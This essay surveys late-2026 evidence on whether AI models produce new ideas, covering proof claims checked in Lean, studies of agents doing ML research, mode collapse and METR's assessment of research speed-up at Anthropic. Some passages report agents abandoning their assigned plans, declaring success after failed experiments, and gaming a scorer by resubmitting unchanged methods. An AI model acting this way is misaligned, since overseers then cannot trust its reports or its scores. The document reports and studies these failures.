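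The researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams then noticed that, as a step towards the paper's main result, the model had apparently proved that a circuit for finding repeated items must grow faster than the list, needing at least *n*(log *n*)*ᵃ* gates for some positive *a*. Researchers had been stuck on proving limits of this kind for general circuits since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced the result, and that Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its importance.

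These were the latest reported checks of the main claims by early December 2026:

| Claim | Checks |
|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture false | Nine mathematicians verified and simplified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture false in three or more dimensions | METR lists it as resolved |
| More zeta zeros on the line | Anthropic's mathematicians examined it, and Lean accepts it |
| Navier–Stokes problem solved | Lean accepts a proof that differs from the paper |
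| No zeta zeros beyond 11/12 | Dunn believes it, and specialists are reviewing it |
| Kakeya conjecture true in every dimension | OpenAI released the model's text for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | Lean proof public, with an expert review under way in late October |
| Yang–Mills theory sound | Committee accepts the Lean proof, but the written proof was still private in November |
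| Matrix exponent exactly 9/4 | Lean covers part of it, and no independent review has appeared |
| Faster-growing circuits needed to find repeats | No full Lean check or peer review |

The evidence that models can have new mathematical ideas doesn't depend on the lower half of this table. The unit distance proof is enough.

### Why mathematics suits models so well

An exact checker such as Lean is especially useful when most attempts fail. Suppose OpenAI's agents had solved 372 of the 4,000 problems and written a wrong proof for each of the others. A critic that accepted one wrong proof in ten would have let through 363 of them along with the 372 correct proofs. Lean would have let through almost none of the wrong ones, provided each formal statement expressed the right problem.

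This help used to come too late because translating a proof into Lean took experts months or years. In September a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A model that can formalise its own work that quickly can find a mistake during a run and try again. It can get the kind of outside feedback that keeps an agent from drifting, at any hour and without running an experiment.

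Mathematics also has lists of thousands of exactly stated unsolved problems, and everything a solver needs is already written down. Few other subjects have either advantage.

People still have to confirm that a formal statement matches the problem, as the Yang–Mills committee did, and notice which results matter. Lean accepted part of the matrix paper but did not flag the circuit result, which two people found by reading.

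### Solving, inventing and asking

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter about how AI companies approach mathematics. By early October, more than 8,000 of their colleagues had signed it. The signatories warned that using open problems to test models could end lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Problems such as Erdős's have often been valuable because of what people invented while failing to solve them. OpenAI responded by setting up a group of nine mathematicians to advise it, publishing some of its models' reasoning and promising to pay for conferences on the results.

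The letter and Kontorovich's praise are compatible, because he was judging how hard the problem was and the signatories were worried about what solutions leave behind. Gowers's caution, also from May, concerned a different proof. He expected then that models would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The zeta result fits that prediction better than it fits the idea that models only solve problems people had overlooked, since experts already knew how important such a proof would be.

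The record most clearly shows models solving problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine who examined the unit distance proof, observes that mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous work by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some.

There is less evidence that the models produced new methods. A method shows its value by solving other problems, as Guth and Katz's tools did. Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and also advises OpenAI, says that a problem's importance depends in the end on "the new avenues it opens up". Sawin tried to extend the unit distance construction to the two most closely related questions, about the number of different distances and about points in three dimensions, and met serious obstacles in both. Bloom found no powerful new geometric tools in the construction,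 although he expects number theorists to look for other geometry problems that their subject can solve. Claude's argument about zeta zeros is the best candidate for a new method so far, and the proof of the matrix limit would be another if it turns out to be correct. Both are too recent for anyone to know how widely they will apply.

Models show little sign yet of posing fruitful questions of their own. They do ask themselves smaller questions while solving a problem. For example, the trace behind the unit distance proof contains the remark that number fields "deserve a closer look", and they turned out to be the right place to search. But people had already decided that the larger problem mattered. Gowers guesses that models will soon also be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The circuit result suggests that one part of this was still missing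 in November, because the model had apparently answered a question that researchers had pursued for fifty years, and the paper used the answer only as a step towards something else.

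## Can models carry their own ideas to a result in other sciences?

In most sciences, an idea has to be tested by experiment, and no program like Lean can confirm that the experiment supports it. In machine learning, where experiments run on computers, agents can now do nearly all the practical work. They improve on existing methods when every attempt gets a score, but they have done badly on open questions, where someone has to judge whether a result means anything.

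### Ideas that scored well until people tried them

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested whether a model could propose research projects as well as experts could. Forty-nine researchers wrote ideas for projects on language models, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others. Then 79 researchers, including some of the writers, rated the ideas without knowing where each came from.

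According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs ideas with similar records. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct. Reviewers still judged the system's ideas more novel than the experts', by a statistically significant margin.

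But the reviewers had seen only proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry out 43 of the ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from experts. Each idea went at random to an experienced researcher who had chosen its topic. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about it, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing whose ideas they were. These are the average scores out of 10:

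| Measure | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. Si and colleagues found a significant lead on some measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because reviews of the same project are not independent.

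Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the drop. Six of the model's ideas originally included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these had excited reviewers because native speakers would have judged the results. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions. A more important reason is that people reading a proposal tended to assume the method would work. Once they had results, they could see that a method barely improved on a simple prompt or used too much computing.

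Expert reviewers were also bad at choosing among these ideas. Their scores before the experiments were poor predictors of the scores afterwards, and among the model's ideas, the ones they had found more exciting tended to be the less exciting ones once someone had tried them. However, the study covered only new ways of prompting models, and the ideas came from a 2024 model.

### Four attempts at a whole project

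In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to have models do everything from the idea to the finished paper. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro combined pairs of published papers into new ideas, planned experiments and assessed the results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. The process started with more than 135 papers, and Trehan and Chopra chose four projects after asking the source papers' authors for their opinions.

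Three of the four projects failed, one on getting agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and two on world models. The fourth tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, with a method for detecting hallucinations. The method had a serious weakness, and the agents wrote a paper about it. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 papers, including this one. The human reviewer called it technically sound but noted it was mainly a negative result about a borrowed technique.

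Trehan and Chopra describe six failures that kept recurring:

1. The agents fell back on whatever was common in their training data. One had instructions to search for the latest version of a software library, but skipped the search and installed a version it already knew.
2. They abandoned the plan when it became difficult. In one of the world-model projects, training ran into a time limit after 1 percent of the steps, so the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler standard one.
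3. They lost track of earlier decisions. For example, they made up settings that the plan had already fixed.
4. They announced success after experiments that had clearly failed, partly because they relied on their own summaries instead of the raw results.
5. They lacked practical knowledge of the field. In one case they went on to test a hypothesis although the standard method they were comparing against was performing 95 percent below its published level.
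6. They designed weak experiments. They ran one with a single random seed, which makes it hard to tell a real effect from luck.

Abandoning the plan was among the main causes of failure in all three failed projects. People also helped more than the word "autonomous" suggests, since they stopped most of the failed experiments and toned down the successful paper's claims. The list is based on only four ideas, each tried once or twice with 2025 models, so it is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often.

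### Two questions whose answers were not yet public

Conference acceptance is weak evidence of good research. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted. For these reasons, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026).

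One question was whether a model's personality can be divided into traits that people can control separately by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm, without knowing the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and internet access.

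The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the agent software. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the personality question, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. On the detector question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called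 "a huge leap".

A failed test may mean that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak. For example, if a small experiment has a 30 percent chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that gives up after one failure will discard 70 percent of its good ideas. The agents here began with their most ambitious ideas, so they discarded those first.

Another copy of the model also reviewed the agents' drafts, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its reviews included many of the faults that the human graders later found, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents could have started fresh copies of themselves that knew nothing about the failed approaches, but rarely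 did. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Unlike the agents in Trehan and Chopra's study, these agents did not exaggerate their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. They were worse at following instructions over several days, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used real data, while the first had mostly used artificial data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced nothing new of importance. The failure is therefore probably not specific to one model or one piece of software.

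Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The task also required a paper, so an agent that found nothing worth publishing had to write one anyway.

### When every attempt gets a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The model's task was to find training methods that reduce ten faults in smaller language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

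Researchers had already built public tests for these faults, which made success measurable. Suppose a model scores *s*₀ on a test before training and *s* afterwards, where 1 is perfect. The training has closed a share

*c* = (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀)

of the gap. Going from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, closes a quarter of it. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares,

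(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₖ*)^(1/*k*).

This is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read the earlier results, wrote down a method before testing it, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result and disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agent shared the score with the others and began its next attempt in a fresh session, with notes on what it had tried.

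Scores rose for all ten faults. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent in a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

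For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer of about 150, so its score exaggerates how good it was. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, it would be about 2 points too high. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, so their early proposals were generally worse. The study is therefore better evidence for the value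 of repeated testing than for the quality of the agents' individual ideas.

Most of those ideas were not very original. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods had the small model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a paper from 2023. The variety of methods fell slightly during the runs while the scores kept rising. In Boden's terms, this was exploration within a small area.

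The agents produced more original methods when the software accepted only those that a model judged novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy, where the human ideas scored 36, and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, where they scored 41. In the safety audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Agents that started from a researcher's idea also did no better than agents that started without one, in 30 runs of each. But all the agents had read the published literature, so they always had human ideas to work from.

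Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method because it could score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research without good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. Kirgis and colleagues avoided much of this danger by using graders who had spent months on the same question, but no such graders exist for a question that nobody has answered.

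### An enzyme system in bacterial viruses

Biologists have no score for whether an unfamiliar piece of DNA matters. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude found a piece of DNA that might matter, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

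Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that they narrowed these to 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to the gene for an enzyme of this type and the gene for an unknown protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Scientists had already identified the enzyme, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. Anthropic named the system ART.

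Anthropic's scientists then made the system in their laboratory and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. This suggests the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is. Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes, despite Financial Express's headline. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Other scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic announced it.

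Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched that research. The team had studied ART and related molecules for four years without publishing its findings, and had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

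Outsiders can't easily check either account. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If several groups were close to the same discovery, Claude is more likely to have reached it without Mestre's help. If Mestre is right about what his team knew, the idea was new to Claude, but his team already had it. The agents would still deserve credit for picking out in a day something that specialists thought worth years of study.

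### Which step fails most often?

The main reason for failure has changed as models have improved. In Trehan and Chopra's attempts with 2025 models, execution failed most often. By mid-2026, agents could execute a machine-learning project, and the projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed mainly because of poor judgement. The agents trusted weak tests, treated fatal criticisms like minor ones, and kept going when they should have started again.

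Judgement is probably the main bottleneck for current agents, but the evidence comes from very few projects. In the two studies that used Opus 4.8, the model kept improving its results when a test evaluated them, and it failed when it had to evaluate them itself. However, the tasks also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method in half an hour, and the literature already contained approaches that worked.

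Models are also weak at choosing among ideas, as are people. Si and colleagues' reviewers preferred the model's ideas until they saw results. An agent that could run many experiments might make up for this by testing more ideas, provided it could tell whether a failure was due to the idea or to the test.

Good judgement is harder to define. The copy of the model that reviewed the drafts was right to reject them, but that is weak evidence of judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right. The agents also needed to know which fault mattered most and what to try instead. Experienced researchers may get this from the kind of hunches that Lee thinks models can't build up after training. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked judgement, lacked creativity, or had become stuck on their first conclusions. A better reviewer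 might fix poor judgement, and a fresh start might free an agent from an early conclusion, but neither would help much if the agent had no better idea.

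## Do more copies and more computing bring more new ideas?

More copies of a model usually bring more ideas, but the number of ideas grows much more slowly than the number of copies, because the copies tend to produce the same ones. A company with enough computing power can start a million agents, but if they all begin with the same weights and prompt, they differ only in the random choices the software makes as they write.

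### Why copies repeat one another

Mode collapse is the tendency of a model to give a narrow set of similar outputs when many different ones are possible. Part of the cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A common form of this training aims for

*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*),

where *p*(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets how closely the model has to stay to its original behaviour. Suppose two metaphors start out equally likely, and the reward for one is higher by 3*β*. After training, the model gives that metaphor 20 times as often. When *β* is small, even a slight preference for the familiar answer can remove most of the variety.

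Using different models doesn't necessarily help. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for the same tendency in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The poems covered 15 forms and 248 subjects, and models wrote the 70,680 prompts so that no single wording would shape the results. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. The Ministral models began 17 percent of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Other words were particular to certain models. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2 percent.

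Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and the most common 1 percent of words accounted for 46 to 62 percent of all occurrences, depending on the model. The figure was 25 percent in 1,442 published poems by people. Part of this gap comes from the size of the collections, because a larger collection contains more rare words. For example, if a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, the top 1 percent of words account for 39 percent of occurrences in a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 53 percent in one of 10,000.

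The models also used many words and rhymes only rarely. Even the model that rhymed the fewest different words rhymed almost 3,800. Some of the rarest words were simply errors, such as "unwavsystem" for "unwav'ring". The study tested only open models with at most 32 billion weights. It is also better evidence about habits of wording than about ideas, because a poem can repeat common words and still express a new thought.

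A small calculation shows what a skewed distribution does to a large number of copies. If each attempt produces idea *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of different ideas after *n* independent attempts is

*D*(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*].

The table assumes that 10,000 ideas are possible and ranks them from most to least likely.

| Attempts | Different ideas if all are equally likely | If probability is proportional to 1/rank | If probability is proportional to 1/rank² |
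|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 74 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 510 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 6,300 | 2,800 | 140 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,600 | 430 |

In the last column, a hundred times as many attempts give only about ten times as many ideas. The Stanford system produced about 200 distinct research ideas in 4,000 attempts, which falls between the totals of about 1,500 and 87 that the two skewed cases would give.

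The table counts every idea equally, but the best ideas could be among the rarest. If so, running more copies could be worthwhile even if nearly all of them repeated one another, as long as something could pick out the exceptions.

### Making the copies differ

Changing the wording of a prompt is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do little, since every model in the poem study still wrote about light across 70,680 different prompts. Changing the material seems to work better. When Geng and colleagues had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, two versions of the instruction gave similar numbers of distinct sentences. Longer starting sentences usually led to more variety, with a correlation of up to 0.64, though the correlation was weak or absent for film scripts. For research, this would mean giving each agent different papers or data instead of asking the same question in different words.

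Developers can also have the software reject familiar ideas, as in Anthropic's study of automated safety research. But variety is only useful if some of the unusual ideas are good.

Evolutionary search deals with this by testing every attempt and building on the best. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of scored programs. It shows a language model some of the better ones and asks for changes, then runs the new versions and adds the good ones to the collection. The next attempt starts from an improved program, which makes the model more likely to produce ideas it would almost never have had at the beginning.

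Suppose a discovery needs four steps, and a model has a 1 percent chance of getting each one right. Independent copies that try all four at once succeed about once in 100 million attempts. If a test can confirm each correct step, and the next attempt can start from there, the search needs about 400 attempts on average. But this works only if each step raises the test score by itself. If the first three steps make a program slower and the fourth makes it much faster, a simple search will discard the first step.

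Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important operation in its Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut their training time by 1 percent. A later method, TTT-Discover, also changes the model's weights by reinforcement learning while it works on a problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who developed it, reported in January 2026 that it improved on the best known result for all five problems they tried, at very little cost. These are real improvements on known measures, but they give little evidence about problems without a score.

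Agents can also pass results to one another directly, which saves them from repeating failed attempts and lets one agent finish what another started. But they may all follow the same early success, which may be why the methods in the safety study became slightly less varied. Developers can slow this down by keeping some groups separate for a while, but the groups then duplicate more of each other's work.

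### Has the rate of discovery risen?

If more computing brings more ideas, the effect should eventually appear in public records of discoveries. In August 2026 METR collected every such record it could find and looked for a change of slope around January. It found the sharpest rise in software vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Marked as involving AI |
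|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

The markers don't reliably show which faults were found with AI. For cURL, most of them show only that the discoverer worked for an AI security company, and other discoverers may have used AI without mentioning it. The counts also don't account for severity. In cURL, 14 of the 36 faults were above low severity, up from 2 of 9 the year before, but only 3 of those 14 had an AI marker.

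VulnCheck, a security company, counted 45 percent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10 percent. Many of the extra vulnerabilities may be unimportant, or attackers may not have exploited them yet, since they sometimes take months or years to do so.

METR thinks mathematics probably sped up too. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics preprints in July, compared with 377 in January, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. Lists of open problems are a better measure because someone drew them up in advance. By August, AI had helped resolve three entries on five such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions and half of a problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green.

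These numbers are too small to show much. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians resolved 13 problems on Green's list, or just under two a year. METR found three more resolutions between December and August, one of them partial, and attributed only two of them to AI. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in eight months would still be about one in eight. The list of Erdős problems is longer, but its dates are unreliable, and the number of solutions had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

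The third group was seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, and none showed a clear acceleration. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 through better software. A language model was credited in only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for little of the total progress. AI did set the latest accepted record for training a program to recognise small images, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by 23 percent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

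One of the seven may have improved sharply since then. The best exponent for multiplying large matrices fell by only 0.0024 in six improvements after 2010. In October, OpenAI claimed a method that would lower the exponent by 0.12, about 50 times as much, but the method is still in dispute. The mathematical results that OpenAI announced in September and October also came too late for METR's count, so the August record is out of date for the fields where the largest claims came afterwards.

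METR offers four possible reasons for the differences between fields. It warns that some mistakes probably remain because agents collected and analyzed the data.

One possible reason for the rise is spending. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If spending explains the rise, more computing does lead to more discoveries in a field with many separate programs to search and a quick way to test whether an attack works. Models may instead be better at some kinds of discovery than others, because of their training or the nature of the problems.

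The other two explanations are that some fields have better data, which makes a rise easier to see, and that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Companies do announce some gains. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training run that made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Secrecy can't easily explain why Stockfish's progress hasn't sped up, since anyone can contribute to it, but it could hide a large change in how quickly companies improve their own models.

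### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence about an AI company's own research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

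The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this number. If the rate has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's contribution.

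Measuring an acceleration in AI capabilities doesn't show what caused it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to models that write reasoning traces. People could have caused that acceleration by inventing a better method. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power at Anthropic. It also considered a research breakthrough, new data and more hiring, but these couldn't explain why the acceleration had lasted so long.

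Outsiders can't check most of that reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although the companies give it access to their models. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least once. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

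Other measures of AI's contribution give much higher numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By the third quarter, engineers were merging on average more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

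METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In a survey from May, METR (2026) explains that people may use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who makes 50 graphs in the time five used to take makes graphs ten times as fast, but her research has hardly sped up if she needed only five.

Anthropic's position changed over a few months. It plans stricter security and monitoring if progress reaches a threshold it calls "dramatically accelerated", and in August it said its models had not reached that threshold. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's higher figure includes models that Anthropic had not released.

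Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. In the amended version, quoted by thezvi, the company writes that it "may imminently meet" its definition. But Infobae reports that the sentence refers to internal estimates and expectations about future models, not current ones.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic already meets the definition. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the definition requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's best estimate roughly matches that doubling, but its confidence interval extends well below two. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, while the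 definition concerns overall capabilities. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. One could reasonably accept all of METR's numbers and still doubt that Anthropic meets the definition.

None of these figures measures how many new ideas AI produces. A company could improve its models faster by running more experiments on ideas it already had, or by fixing faults sooner. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own, although METR saw signs that this might soon change. So the assessment is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research by people, and weaker evidence that many copies of a model produce new ideas without people.

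### What extra copies cannot speed up

A research project can't go faster than its slowest part allows. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes half the time and becomes 45 times as fast. The project then goes 1.96 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. The half is an invented number, but it shows that 45 times as much code is compatible with a mere doubling of progress.

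Experiments often take up much of the remaining time. More copies can run experiments side by side if there are enough chips or laboratories, but they can't shorten a long training run or make cells grow faster. When each experiment depends on the last, extra copies mostly have to wait. They could use that time to design better experiments, which might reduce the waiting.

Checking is another limit, especially where people have to do it. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would prove more than a thousand conjectures a month and solve at least a million problems by the end of the year, few of which people would understand. OpenAI claimed far fewer results, 372, in its October release, but many of the papers still had few readers. Copies can use proof checkers to do much of the work of verifying a proof, but METR points out that most scientists' work can't be judged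 by a single number. Extra copies are therefore likely to help first in fields where results are easy to test, and success there may not be a good predictor of success in other fields.

Someone also has to choose the problems. METR quotes several developers who say their systems made discoveries without expert prompting, but notes that expertise can be hidden in the choice of problem, the training and the checking. A person with no training in mathematics could ask Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had spent more than a century establishing that it mattered. Copies that choose their own problems might all choose the same few, for the same reason they write about light.

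Even with good problems and quick tests, ideas may get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, halved about every 13 years across the American economy. One of METR's series shows a similar slowdown. Some programs for solving a common type of planning problem once roughly doubled in speed each year through better software alone, but Gurobi, a leading one, got only 0.6 to 13.1 percent faster a year from 2022 to 2025.

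If copies of a model were as useful as the researchers in Bloom's data, a thousandfold increase in researchers would offset about ten halvings of research productivity, enough for 130 years of steady growth at the old pace. But research gets harder as progress accumulates, so if growth were ten times as fast, productivity would halve every 1.3 years instead of every 13. The number of useful copies, not counting those that repeat one another's ideas, would then have to double every 1.3 years to keep up that pace.
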